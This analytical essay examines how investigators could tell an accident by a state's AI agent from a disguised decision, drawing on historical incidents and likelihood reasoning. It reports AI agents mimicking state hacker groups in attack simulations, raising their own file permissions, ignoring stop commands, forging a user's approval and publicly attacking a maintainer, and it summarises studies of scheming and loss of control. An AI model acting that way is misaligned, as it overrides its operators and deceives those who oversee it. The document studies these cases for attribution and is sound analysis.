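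The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. It attacked two simulated networks, one modelled on a company and the other on a pair of organisations in a military exercise, and a second AI defended them after a head start of 30 minutes. There were 20 experiments, covering five groups, two networks and two defending models. The attackers took over between 2 and 12 machines in each of the ten attempts on the company network. On the military network, which was divided into separate segments, the defenders won or the two sides reached a stalemate.

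In the ten successful attacks, between 55 per cent (Lazarus) and 80 per cent (Cozy Bear) of the techniques that the agents used also appear in the catalogue entry for the group they were imitating. Balassone and colleagues conclude in their abstract that analysts could plausibly mistake the imitations for the real groups. In their discussion they say almost the opposite, that the traces bear little resemblance to the assigned groups and are too generic to tell apart. The numbers give some support to both statements, because most of the techniques an agent used were also its group's, but it used at most about a third of the group's techniques that were possible on the network.

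The better-supported finding is that the agents behaved generically. All 20 attacks began with scanning, a search for available services and password guessing. In eight of the ten successful attacks, the agent took over the defenders' management software and gave commands through it, a technique that appears in none of the five groups' entries. No agent broke in by phishing, wrote custom malware, encrypted its communications or covered its tracks, though some of the real groups are known for those things. How badly an 80 per cent match would mislead an analyst also depends on how well the same traces match the other four groups. The shared opening suggests that they would match fairly well.

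There are three reasons to be cautious about the study's results. Every main experiment used one model and one set of supporting software, so the sameness may partly reflect those choices. The model also drafted the analysis of the logs, which a person then checked. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the company that built the agents.

More importantly, the experiments concern only attribution by technique. An analyst looking at the imitation Lazarus would also ask which servers it used, who had paid for them, what North Korea stood to gain and whether any intelligence service had overheard the planning. Evidence of that sort settled the NotPetya and Olympics cases, and it can't be convincingly forged with a prompt written from a public web page. AI may more easily cause confusion. If many governments' agents behave alike, investigators will have more suspects in the first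 days after an attack, and the state responsible can wait to see whether they find its servers before it decides which denial to make.

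## How were earlier claims of a technical accident tested?

Claims of a technical accident are easier to find outside cyberspace, because a government can hardly deny owning a missile that has landed in a neighbour's town. Russia never said that NotPetya was its own worm and had got out of control, but India and China have both admitted that something of theirs crossed a border and denied that it was deliberate. Ships' officers have said much the same about cables they cut in the Baltic. None of these cases involved AI, but outsiders faced the same problem as state A's victim, and they have had months or years to check the stories.

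### India's missile in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos supersonic cruise missile crashed near the city of Mian Channu, about 125 kilometres inside Pakistan. It carried no warhead and damaged a wall, and nobody reported any injuries. Pakistan's army announced the intrusion the next day. On 11 March India's defence ministry admitted the missile was Indian, blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and ordered a high-level inquiry, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022).

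The inquiry reached a different explanation, which Kadidal (2022), writing for the defence publisher Janes, reported as human error. In August the air force dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures. Most of what outsiders know about the launch itself comes from a lawsuit by one of them, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, who challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court. The air force told the court that the missile's combat connectors had stayed attached to a junction box. According to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024), it added that the crew knew this and failed to stop the launcher's commander from "committing an unsafe act of launching the Combat Missile".

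On this account a person launched the missile, so "technical malfunction" was at best an incomplete explanation. It is still unclear what the commander thought he was doing. The ministry had spoken of maintenance, the air force's court papers mentioned an inspection for which a convoy was going to travel by road, and NDTV described a simulation exercise. One guess that fits these descriptions fairly well is that the commander was running a practice launch and believed the missile was disconnected.

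Sharma's lawsuit is the best evidence for India's central claim. He says he was the engineering officer, followed procedure completely and could not have prevented the launch. He disputes who was at fault, but nothing reported from his case suggests that anyone ordered the launch. An order from above would have cleared him, so he had a strong reason to mention one, though an officer might keep it secret out of loyalty or fear of prosecution.

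Scroll.in's *Accidental firing of missile into Pakistan caused loss of Rs 24 crore* reports that Pakistan rejected what it called India's "purported closure" of the incident and asked for a joint investigation, which India did not agree to. Some Pakistani writers went further. Kazmi, of a strategic studies institute in Islamabad, accused the air force of releasing selected information, and Khalid reports a theory that India fired the missile to test how Pakistan would respond.

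Nobody has produced evidence for the theory beyond the fact that India could have learned something from the launch. The theory isn't absurd, since a government that wanted to run such a test would choose an unarmed missile and an unimportant target. But calling the launch an accident also embarrassed India. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports that India's lawyer said in court that "we stood embarrassed before the international community" and that the launch could have led to war. He was arguing for an officer's dismissal, so he had a reason to stress how serious the mistake was, but a government that had staged the launch would be unlikely to want to repeat that in public a year later.

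### China's balloon over the United States

At the end of January 2023 a Chinese balloon about 60 metres tall drifted over Alaska and western Canada and then across the United States. The Pentagon made this public on 2 February. The next day the Chinese foreign ministry issued its *Remarks on the Unintended Entry of a Chinese Unmanned Airship* (2023), describing the balloon as a civilian craft used mainly for weather research. It said that westerly winds had blown the balloon, which had little ability to steer, far off its planned course, and that its entry was due to force majeure. An American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February.

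The ministry had made claims about what the balloon was and how it got there. American investigators tested the first by photographing the balloon from a U-2 aircraft and recovering the wreckage from the sea. The State Department said the balloon carried several antennas suited to collecting communications, and solar panels large enough to power its sensors. The department also linked it to a surveillance programme that had flown over more than 40 countries. If the department is right, the ministry's description of the balloon was false.

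Later American statements gave more support to China's account of the route. The Washington Post reported in mid-February that American agencies had tracked the balloon since its launch from Hainan, and that analysts were considering whether winds had pushed it off a course towards Guam. In June President Biden said that it had blown off course and that Xi Jinping had not known where it was. The Pentagon said the same month that the balloon had not collected intelligence while it crossed the country, partly because of American countermeasures. In September General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, said that the balloon's motor could not have worked against winds at that height.

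American officials therefore came to accept something close to the part of the claim they had most reason to doubt. They based this judgment mostly on secret tracking data, and China published no flight records that would have let others check it.

*Beijing and the Balloon*, from the United States Institute of Peace, considers another possible explanation, that the Chinese army sent the balloon to damage relations with the United States. The balloon appeared just before Secretary of State Antony Blinken was due to visit Beijing, and he postponed the trip. Some observers suspected the same motive in 2011, when the army tested its new J-20 stealth fighter during a visit by the American defence secretary. The institute finds it far from clear whether this was the motive in either case.

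If that had happened, the foreign ministry could have sincerely called the event an accident, because it might only have repeated what the army had told it. State A's foreign ministry would be in the same position, since its diplomats rely on what the cyber unit tells them. Even if the government is evidently sincere, someone in the unit may have chosen the hospital.

China also called the event isolated, according to VOV World, although it had already admitted that a second balloon had strayed over Latin America. Balloons that can barely steer would be expected to stray more than once, but after two such cases it is harder to call another one unforeseen.

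### The drones over Poland

On the night of 9 September 2025 Russia attacked Ukraine with more than 400 drones, and some of them flew on into Poland. *Moscow's drones over Poland* (Turko, 2025) reports that Prime Minister Donald Tusk counted 19, the first at 11.30 p.m. and the last at 6.30 a.m. Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down three or four. Militarnyi's *Number of Drones That Flew Into Poland in September Exceeded Official Figure* (2025) reported the discovery of a 21st wreck in October.

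Russia denied targeting Poland and implied that its drones couldn't fly that far. The accident claim came from its ally Belarus. General Pavel Muraveiko, the head of the Belarusian general staff, said that Russian and Ukrainian jamming had thrown the drones off course, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*. He also said that Belarus had warned Poland that they were coming, and the head of Poland's armed forces confirmed this. The warning is slight evidence against a planned provocation, unless Russia had hidden the plan from Belarus.

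The wreckage refuted the argument about range. Polish authorities and journalists identified the aircraft as Russian, and most likely as Gerberas, cheap drones that Russia uses as decoys to keep Ukrainian air defences busy. But this identification also made an accident more plausible. Meduza's *Poland's unwanted visitors* explains that Gerberas probably navigate with basic satellite antennas. These are easy to jam (drown out the satellite signal) or spoof (feed the receiver a false one). Mariusz Cielma, who edits a Polish military magazine, nevertheless rejected the idea that Ukrainian jamming had pushed the drones into Poland.

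Much of the case against an accident rests on the number of drones. Foreign Minister Radek Sikorski said that one or two might have malfunctioned, but that it "defies imagination" that 19 did, according to Newsday. This is arithmetically right if the drones went astray independently. If each of 400 drones had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending up in Poland, the expected number there would be 0.4, and the chance of 19 would be practically zero.

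But one powerful jamming transmitter near a flight path can mislead every drone that passes, so 19 strays may be little more surprising than one. It is better to compare that night with others. By the Associated Press's count, Russia had fired at least 35,698 attack drones at Ukraine since January, and jamming was common throughout. Yet Polish leaders described the September intrusion as unprecedented in scale, so either the jamming or the routes that Russia programmed must have been different that night.

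The drones' routes are weaker evidence of a deliberate incursion than they first appear. Euromaidan Press' *Russia programmed drones along previously used violation routes* quotes researchers who concluded from the path's resemblance to those of earlier intrusions that Russia had chosen it deliberately. But drones misled by a fixed transmitter would also tend to follow similar paths. *What Were Russian Gerbera Drones Really Looking for in Poland?*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, notes that the routes passed near two long-range radar posts. However, eastern Poland contains many military sites, and 19 flight paths would probably pass near some of them by chance.

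Prosecutors found no explosives on the recovered drones. That is consistent with stray decoys, but also with a deliberate test of NATO's reaction, since a government that wanted to avoid starting a war would send unarmed drones. Poland told the UN Security Council that 19 violations over seven hours could not be an accident, and Germany's defence minister agreed that Russia had acted deliberately. President Trump said it might have been a mistake. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare expert at the British institute RUSI, told the Associated Press that intent is hard to prove but that several lost drones start to look deliberate.

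In May 2026, three Ukrainian drones aimed at Russia also strayed into Latvia after reported jamming, according to Wikipedia's *2025 Russian drone incursion into Poland*. The incident contributed to the Latvian prime minister's resignation. Ukraine depends on Latvia's support and had strong reason to avoid this. Jamming can therefore send drones into a NATO country against their owner's wishes, though three is far fewer than the 19 in the Polish incursion.

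No stored flight plan or intercepted order appears to have become public, though either could show whether the drones were meant to enter Poland. Most of the public argument considered only a malfunction or a deliberate attack, but the known facts also fit an accident that the planners knowingly risked. Planners who sent swarms of badly guided decoys close to the Polish border could expect some to cross it, and might have wanted to see how NATO would respond.

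### Anchors in the Baltic

The Baltic cases have produced the most detailed public evidence, because Finland took ships' officers to court. In October 2023 an anchor tore the Balticconnector gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia, and ships have since damaged several seabed cables. Many of the ships had links to Russia, and European governments feared a campaign of sabotage that Moscow could deny. Chinese investigators reportedly accepted that the Hong Kong-flagged *Newnew Polar Bear* had damaged the pipeline, but blamed a storm. Estonia's defence minister found it hard to believe that a captain could drag an anchor so far without noticing.

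The same doubt arose over the *Eagle S*, a tanker that left the Russian port of Ust-Luga in December 2024 under the flag of the Cook Islands. Helsinki District Court's *Judgment of the District Court of Helsinki in the Eagle S case* (2025) contains the prosecution's timeline for Christmas Day:

- At 12.26 pm the anchor damaged EstLink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia. The ship's speed and engine revolutions had dropped sharply.
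- At 3.20 pm the Finnish authorities asked where the anchors were. Two officers replied that both were up and secured.
- Between 6.04 and 6.44 pm the anchor damaged four telecommunications cables.
- At about 6.50 pm the crew hauled in the chain on Finnish orders, and the anchor came off its end.

Investigators matched data from the ship with the times at which the cables failed, and found drag marks and the lost anchor on the seabed. The officers said they hadn't known the anchor was dragging. They said that the chief engineer had blamed the loss of speed on mechanical trouble, that the weather was rough, and that they had answered the Finnish call in good faith because nobody had lowered an anchor.

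The ship's condition supported part of this story. The brake that should have held the anchor was worn out, the chain stopper was loose, a corroded pin had snapped, and someone had attached the rusty securing cable to the wrong place, so the anchor could have fallen without anyone planning it. Prosecutors argued instead that the officers must have known the gear would probably fail, and that they then neglected to find out why the ship had slowed down.

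The ship's records looked suspicious. The Maritime Executive's *Helsinki Court Dismisses Charges in Case of Cable Damage* (2025) reports that the voyage data recorder, the ship's black box, was not working properly, though prosecutors recovered some data from it. They also alleged that the ship's manager had told the master to destroy communications. A saboteur would want to do that, but so would a company facing claims for a genuine accident, and the owners of EstLink 2 alone want about 105 million euros.

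The prosecutors charged the officers only with neglect, which they thought they could prove, and never alleged that the officers meant to cut cables or acted on anyone's orders. This nearly ended the case. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the ship's flag state or the officers' own countries may prosecute them over an "incident of navigation" outside territorial waters. In October 2025 the district court held that losing an anchor through worn-out equipment was such an incident and dismissed the charges, leaving any prosecution to the Cook Islands, Georgia or India.

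The Helsinki Court of Appeal reversed the decision on 27 August 2026. It accepted that the anchor might have fallen by accident but held that what happened after the 3.20 call was not an accident (Martin, 2026, *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*). The crew had given false information and sailed on for more than three hours. The case went back to the district court, but the officers have left Finland, and the Supreme Court has been asked to consider jurisdiction. Dagens PS's *Rättegång efter kabelsabotage* reports that prosecutors want at least two and a half years in prison for each officer.

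In the other Finnish case, the cargo ship *Fitburg*, sailing from St Petersburg to Haifa, dragged its anchor for about 130 kilometres on 31 December 2025 and damaged two telecommunications cables. The anchor's securing mechanism worked. The court found that the crew had raised the anchor before leaving port and that it was down again before the ship left Russian waters. The boatswain helped keep the ship moving, with the anchor still down, for about two hours after the Finnish authorities first made contact, according to PortNews' *Finnish court jails Russian captain and Azerbaijani bosun for Baltic cable damage* (2026).

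On 5 November 2026 the court convicted the captain and the boatswain of aggravated sabotage, sentencing the captain to three and a half years and the boatswain to two years and ten months. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian captain among 2 crew found guilty by Finnish court* (2026) notes that the indictment didn't claim that the captain had explicitly ordered anyone to lower the anchor. The court found instead that both men must have known it was dragging. They deny wrongdoing, and the captain intends to appeal.

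Neither case has linked an officer to a government. Officials from several countries around the North and Baltic seas told Martin's publication, Recorded Future News, that their governments are increasingly confident that the cable breaks were accidents and that the Kremlin didn't direct them. The later *Fitburg* verdict complicates that view only slightly, because a captain can knowingly drag an anchor to avoid delay or trouble with his employer without wanting to cut anything.

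### The ultimatum over Salisbury

In 2018 Britain instead demanded an explanation before Russia had offered one. On 4 March someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified the poison as Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union.

On 12 March Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that there were only two plausible explanations. Either the Russian state had attacked Britain, or it had lost control of its nerve agent and let others get hold of it. According to the UK government transcript, her reasons for thinking Russia highly likely to be responsible included its past production of Novichok and its history of assassinations. Her foreign secretary gave the Russian ambassador 24 hours to explain which it was, both to Britain and to the Organisation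 for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons. May said that without a credible answer, Britain would treat the attack as an unlawful use of force by Russia.

The ultimatum took away most of the value of an accident claim. If Russia said it had lost control of its Novichok, it would have to explain why it still had any six months after inspectors had certified the destruction of its declared chemical weapons, and account for the rest of the stock. In terms of the earlier calculation, Britain had raised C, the burden of making the claim, while leaving R, the response to a believable accident, lower than P, the response to a deliberate attack.

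Russia gave neither answer. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman called May's statement "a circus show", according to Guernsey Press' *Russia highly likely to be behind nerve agent attack* (2018). On 14 March May told Parliament that the only possible conclusion was that the Russian state was culpable, and expelled 23 diplomats whom she described as undeclared intelligence officers. France said the next day that it shared her assessment.

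That conclusion was hasty, because Russia's refusal made a deliberate attack only slightly more likely. A government that had lost some nerve agent would need more than a day to find out. India's inquiry into a missile launch took months, even though it could question the crew. Russia complained that the treaty allows ten days to answer a request for clarification. It also said that other countries could make Novichok, a possibility May's two explanations left out. A state that had lost a secret stockpile might also have kept quiet to avoid admitting it had one.

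The stronger evidence came later. In September 2018 British prosecutors charged two men whom the government identified as GRU officers, after police had reconstructed their journey from airport records and security cameras. In December 2025 a public inquiry into the death of Dawn Sturgess, who had come into contact with the discarded poison months after the attack, concluded that President Putin must have authorised the operation. Russia still denies it. The ultimatum mainly helped politically, by giving Britain's allies a simple reason to act before the investigation had finished.

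### Which signs were worth something

Salisbury is the only one of these cases in which an official inquiry has publicly found that a government ordered the act. The others can only be compared with the best later assessment, so a perfectly disguised government decision would be counted as an accident. Even so, some signs proved much more reliable than others.

The strongest evidence was what people did after someone warned them, and both Finnish cases depended on it. A crew that drags an anchor by accident should want to stop once it knows, and it has the means to stop, so continued dragging in the hours after the call is hard to explain as an accident. This evidence doesn't show whether anyone planned the start of the dragging, or who did. In the hospital case, the victim would want to know how long state A's agent kept working after the first phone call and what the unit did during that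 time.

The condition of the equipment was nearly as useful, since outsiders could inspect it. Worn-out gear made an accidental anchor drop believable on the *Eagle S*, but the *Fitburg*'s gear worked, which made an accident there hard to believe. An owner who neglects a ship's equipment therefore has a better excuse, and so would a state that controls its AI agents poorly.

A claim of an accident was somewhat more believable if the incident harmed the state making the claim. India embarrassed itself, and China lost a visit that its leaders apparently wanted. But people within a government have different interests, as the theory about the Chinese army illustrates. It is also too easy to find a benefit afterwards, because almost any missile or drone that crosses a border reveals something about the other side's defences. This test works best if the victim can say what the other state wanted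 before looking at what happened.

Outsiders learned more from India's dismissal of three officers than from its apology. The punishment alone proves little, because a government can dismiss scapegoats. But it gave Sharma, one of the three, a grievance and a reason to make the air force explain itself in court. If state A dismissed the head of its cyber unit, outsiders could learn a lot from whether he kept quiet.

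A state's attitude to a joint investigation was a misleading sign of whether its account was true. India refused one although its account was probably mostly true. Any air force would want to keep foreigners away from its missile units. Russia proposed one over Salisbury, and the OPCW's Executive Council voted the proposal down in April 2018. A suspect who asks to help run the investigation gives up little and may learn what the investigators know. Outsiders would learn more from an offer to open the state's own records and sites.

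The speed of an admission was a misleading test of whether an accident claim was true. India took two days to admit that the missile was its own, and China admitted that the balloon was its own one day after the Pentagon's announcement. In both cases the other country had already gone public, so a quick admission mainly shows that denying ownership had become pointless. A government hiding a deliberate act could respond even faster, because it could write the statement in advance.

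Repetition misled more people, as when a run of broken cables looked like a deliberate campaign. Many officials now think the breaks came largely from old, badly maintained ships crossing a shallow sea full of cables. Repeated events are strong evidence of a plan only if they don't share an innocent cause, so the number of drones over Poland was weaker evidence than Sikorski thought. AI agents that share a model would share its faults, so several states could suffer similar accidents in the same month without anyone planning them.

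A state's lie about one part of an incident was poor evidence that the rest of its account was false. The balloon that China called a weather balloon was almost certainly a spying device, but it still seems to have drifted off course by accident. State A would probably lie about what its agent was doing in the victim's networks whether or not the attack on the hospital was an accident, because it would want to hide the spying in either case.

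## What evidence separates an accident from a disguised decision?

Outsiders weighed the evidence about the missile, the balloon and the anchors mostly by intuition. Using a likelihood ratio would make this explicit. Here, the ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if officials chose the crossing than if nobody did. Evidence counts only if it is more probable under one explanation than under the other.

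Many facts that sound damning don't help distinguish an accident from a disguised decision. Suppose investigators discover that state A's agent got past the hospital's defences in under an hour. An agent that strayed there would have been as quick as one ordered to attack it, so the agent's speed is no evidence about intent.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Before looking at the details, the victim's analysts think an accident is four times as likely as a disguised decision. The odds of a decision are therefore 1:4, or a probability of 20 per cent.

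They then compare the target with what they already knew about state A's intelligence priorities, which included emergency services. They think a target that officials had chosen would match a known priority 60 per cent of the time, and a target hit by accident 20 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds that officials chose the target triple to 3:4, a probability of about 43 per cent.

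Next, state A refuses to share the agent's logs. The analysts would expect a government hiding an order to refuse 80 per cent of the time, and an honest one to refuse 40 per cent of the time, because a cyber unit's logs contain other secrets. A refusal is therefore twice as likely if the government is hiding an order, which raises the odds that it is hiding one to 6:4, or 60 per cent.

Finally, state A publishes a tidy extract from the log, in which the agent moves from mapping the network to shutting it down without anyone telling it to. If the analysts think an honest unit and a dishonest one are equally likely to produce such an extract, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 6:4.

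A probability of 60 per cent is a weak basis for sanctions. In the deterrence model described earlier, a defender who needs to be 75 per cent sure would still hold back. The result also depends heavily on the analysts' starting odds. The same evidence would have taken them from even odds to 6:1, or 86 per cent, but from 1:20 to only 23 per cent. An ally of state A and an old enemy could therefore agree on every piece of evidence and still reach different verdicts. If they write down their numbers, they can at least see whether they disagree about the evidence or the starting odds.

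The ratios are easy to get wrong. The 3 in the example assumes that the unit's agents work in all kinds of networks, most of them unimportant. If the unit only ever sent its agents into networks on the priority list, any accident would also hit a priority target. The ratio would then fall to 1, and the final probability would fall from 60 to 33 per cent. The 2 for withholding logs may also be too high, since India refused a joint investigation of a launch that was probably an accident.

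Multiplying ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence don't overlap. Suppose the network went down during a strike by ambulance crews, when the victim's emergency services were weakest. If the unit had sent its agent to map hospitals because of the strike, an accident would produce both facts together. Analysts who treated the timing as a second sign of planning and multiplied two full ratios would then be counting one fact twice.

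### Aims, timing and preparation

The victim can collect some evidence without state A's help, starting with what state A gained and lost from the crossing. Shutting down the hospital's network exposed the agent and ended state A's access. If the unit was still collecting useful information there, officials had a reason to leave the network alone, which makes an accident more probable. If the agent had already copied everything the unit wanted, state A lost little from the shutdown.

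Timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a hospital's network went down two days before an international vote on sanctions. Analysts should count how many other dates would have looked just as suspicious. If votes, summits and elections make a third of the days in a year look significant, an accident will fall on one of them a third of the time. If planners would pick such a day two thirds of the time, the timing only doubles the odds that the outage was deliberate.

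Signs of preparation can be much stronger evidence of a deliberate decision. The attackers behind NotPetya put a back door into Ukrainian accounting software well before the attack. In the hospital case, investigators might find that someone bought an administrator's password on a criminal market three weeks before the crossing, or built a tool for the hospital's particular servers before the agent's run began. An agent that strayed would have had to find or make what it needed along the way. Military units prepare tools for targets they may never attack, so even this evidence is not conclusive, but such preparation would be hard to explain if the unit's only task was mapping.

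The lack of such preparation is much weaker evidence, because an agent can write its own tools and find its own passwords whether or not it is acting on orders.

### Whether the effort matched the goal

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked what outsiders could observe if an AI system escaped human control. They interviewed 14 specialists, including security engineers, open-source investigators and AI safety researchers, and listed 12 traces that such a system might leave, ranging from anomalies in procurement records to unexpected connections between servers.

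Three of the specialists assessed how an autonomous agent's behaviour might differ from that of a person using AI as a tool. All three thought the most reliable sign would be output, meaning what the agent produces and how much. A human attacker is short of time and does the minimum. One interviewee gave the example of malicious code, where a person might disguise a single function and rename a few variables, while an autonomous AI might disguise the entire codebase. The interviewees also mentioned a mismatch between skill and purpose, such as an attack with the sophistication expected of a state on an unimportant target.

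Timing is weak evidence of whether a person or an agent was at work. One agent was active on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, which plainly showed it was not a person. But an operator can tell an agent to work only during office hours, and attackers have long added random pauses to make their programs look human.

Bollinger and colleagues were looking for AI that nobody was directing, and explicitly excluded cases where people use AI to do harm. In the hospital case, the agent's thoroughness would prove little, because state A already admits that an agent did the damage, and the agent might have been just as thorough if an officer had told it to disable the hospital.

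Purposeless damage is somewhat better evidence of an accident. If the agent took down the ambulance dispatch system and also wiped the canteen's menus, a planner would have had no obvious reason to want the menus wiped. But an officer could have given a vague order to disable everything, so such damage probably favours an accident only slightly. Precise damage may be more informative, because an agent that disabled only the dispatch system and then stopped would look much more like it had followed a plan.

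One interviewee, a software engineer who had built AI products, argued that trying to tell agents from people by their technical traces "will be futile" because agents increasingly use the same devices, accounts and interfaces as people do. The engineer recommended applying the same security practices to both and concentrating on whether their actions were harmful.

This objection matters less when both sides agree that an agent was in the network. It matters a great deal if state A's agent mapped the network but an officer then took over the session and typed the command that shut the network down. The accident claim would then depend on whether a person or a program issued the command, which the engineer considered hopeless to determine. The hospital could tell from its records that the command came from state A's servers, but not who or what issued it. Only records on state A's side could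 settle that.

### Conduct after discovery

The Finnish cases depended on what the crews did after the authorities called them. That reasoning needs adjusting for AI, because an agent may keep going after its operators want it to stop. One user reported online that an agent with access to an email account deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the user repeatedly told it to stop. If state A's agent was still active six hours after the victim's first phone call, the unit may have wanted it to continue, or may have been unable to stop it.

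Concealment is equally ambiguous. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, lists seven signs that a system may be escaping control. They include deceiving people, acquiring resources without permission and trying to avoid shutdown or correction, for instance by hiding errors. An agent that deleted the traces of its break-in might have done so unprompted, or because it was told not to get caught, which is an ordinary order for a spying tool. In either case, the deletion would not show that anyone chose to shut down the hospital.

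The actions of the people in the unit are better evidence. They could have cancelled the agent's passwords, cut off its servers, told the victim which machines it had altered and explained how to repair them. Such help would harm state A's own spying, since a list of altered machines also shows where its spies had reached. An honest government might still hesitate for that reason, and a dishonest one could offer help once the damage had served its purpose. Help that arrives while ambulances are still being diverted is therefore more convincing than help that arrives a week later.

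### Instructions, and who wrote them

State A holds most of the remaining evidence. The largest public collection of comparable records comes from ordinary users who post transcripts of AI systems misbehaving. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched these transcripts for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that the system's users or developers did not intend. All three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank.

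Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected nearly 3.4 million posts from the social network X, covering October 2025 to March 2026. An inexpensive AI model discarded the obviously irrelevant ones, which left 183,420. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each post from 0 to 9 for how strong and credible its evidence of scheming was. A post needed at least 5 to count, which required a transcript or screenshot and a judgement that scheming was more plausible than a mundane explanation. The model had to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. Merging duplicates left 698 incidents.

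To check the scoring, two people rated 52 posts by the same rules. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they agreed with each other at 0.70, and the model agreed with their joint verdict at 0.77. Most scores were low even among the posts that counted. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. The researchers say plain incompetence might explain the most damaging incidents, such as deleted databases, better than scheming does.

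The method separates scheming from malfunction, but both would be accidents in the hospital case, because nobody ordered either. It treats deliberate misuse by the user as noise and gives it a score of 1. A disguised decision would therefore be excluded from the data if the model classified it as misuse, and could score highly as scheming if the disguise worked. Assuming an error when in doubt is sensible for researchers who don't want to exaggerate a new danger, but a victim that adopted the same rule would accept almost any accident claim that wasn't absurd.

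An agent's instructions can serve as evidence, as they did in the incident that scored 8. An agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing graphs. When a volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later published its standing instructions, which did not explicitly tell it to behave like that, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues concluded that malicious instructions were probably not the cause.

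That is a reasonable conclusion if the published text was complete. But if the owner had told the agent to attack Shambaugh, any instructions he published would also have looked harmless. State A's instructions would be equally weak evidence unless someone outside the unit could confirm them. Even confirmed, harmless instructions would not be enough to show an accident. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people divided each attack into small tasks that looked innocent separately, so investigators would need to see every instruction the unit gave to any copy of the agent.

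An apparent order in the records can also lead investigators to mistake an accident for a decision. One user reported that Claude wrote itself a message approving the release of a website, released it, deleted files in the process and then claimed that the user had sent the message. So if investigators found an approval for the hospital attack in state A's log, they would still have to connect it to a particular person's login.

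### Permissions and the invited accident

An agent that was only supposed to map networks needed to read information, and perhaps to install a few tools. If it also had software for wiping servers, investigators would want to know why, but they couldn't assume that a person had given it that access. In another incident reported online, an agent running on Google's Gemini model edited a configuration file to change its own access from read to write. Investigators therefore need a history of who or what changed the agent's permissions, and when.

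That history is also the best evidence of an invited accident. The absence of an order can't distinguish an invited accident from a genuine one, because neither involves an order. Suppose the victim's analysts originally gave accidents 80 per cent, then split that into 50 for a genuine accident and 30 for an invited one, leaving 20 for a disguised decision. They then learn that, a week before the crossing, the unit stopped requiring a person to approve each intrusion, with no technical reason.

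Analysts might expect such a change in 10 per cent of genuine accidents, 80 per cent of invited ones and 40 per cent of disguised decisions, since an officer who has picked the target can just approve the attack. Multiplying these figures by the starting probabilities gives a ratio of 5 to 24 to 8. The probability of a genuine accident falls from 50 to 14 per cent, that of an invited accident rises from 30 to 65, and that of a disguised decision rises only from 20 to 22. Analysts who considered only genuine accidents and disguised decisions would have had to count this evidence towards one of them, although it mainly supports an invited accident.

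### Logs and reasoning text

A well-kept log of an agent's work records what the agent received, what it produced and which tools it used at each step, but other records usually exist too. Bollinger and colleagues describe how a computer's operating system can separately record the files a program opens and the other programs it starts, in records that are hard for the agent itself to alter. Investigators could compare the log with these records and with the hospital's own records of when each machine received a command.

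A missing log is ambiguous evidence, since some businesses that rent AI models can turn off the vendor's logging for privacy. If a unit always kept logs but turned them off on the morning of the crossing, that would be much harder to explain than never having kept them, which suggests carelessness or caution about the unit's own secrets.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators who treat this text as a confession may be misled. In one reported case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex noted in its reasoning that it was allowed only to read files, then gave itself more access and wrote one anyway. Shaffer Shane and colleagues advise caution with incidents that rest mainly on such text, because research has shown that it doesn't always reflect what produced the model's behaviour. They put more trust in what a system observably did.

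Reasoning text can still help by connecting the task to the damage. An agent might explain that it will restart a device to read its settings, and the hospital's records might show that the restart brought down everything attached to that device. That is a specific route to an accident, and the victim can check each step of it. If the text begins instead with a search for whichever system the hospital could least do without, someone or something had set damage as the goal, and investigators would return to the instructions. (Whether state A could forge a set of records that passed all these checks is a separate problem.)

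### Training history and repeat runs

Some faults should be visible before the crossing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues include among their seven signs a system that competently pursues the wrong goal after appearing to have the right one in training, and a system that gradually drifts from its intended behaviour. If state A's agent had such a fault, it would probably have shown up in earlier tests or in other organisations' use of the same model. The report's warning scale similarly places isolated incidents in real use at level 2 of 5, and a consistent pattern across several deployments at level 3.

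Records of earlier faults would make state A's claim of an accident more believable but its conduct less excusable. A test report from the previous month showing the agent shutting down networks it was supposed to map would be good evidence that it did so again without orders, but also that the unit sent it into a hospital's network knowing of the fault. Records that the unit had trained its agent to disable hospitals would point towards a decision, though armed forces practise many things they don't intend to do in peacetime.

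Investigators could also run the agent again. A good way to examine an accident claim is to keep the system the same, change the circumstances and observe how often the behaviour occurs. This method comes from research on testing AI, which writes the probability of a behaviour, v, as p(v | π, θ), where π is the circumstances and θ is the system's hidden properties. Bollinger and colleagues borrow the formula to think about spotting attacks on live networks.

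Suppose investigators ran the agent with its original instructions 200 times in a copy of the hospital's network, and it disabled the network in 10 of those runs. The agent could then have attacked without the order that state A denies giving. If they restored the rule requiring human approval and the agent did no damage in another 200 runs, they would know that dropping the rule had made the attack possible. They would then investigate whoever dropped it.

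Failing to reproduce the behaviour would be less conclusive. Suppose the agent disables a network once in every 200 runs on average. Investigators who ran it 200 times would have a more than one-in-three chance of never seeing this happen. If the unit had run the agent on 300 mapping tasks, the chance of at least one disabled network would have been about 78 per cent. Before ruling out an accident because the behaviour is rare, investigators would need to know how many times the unit had run its agents.

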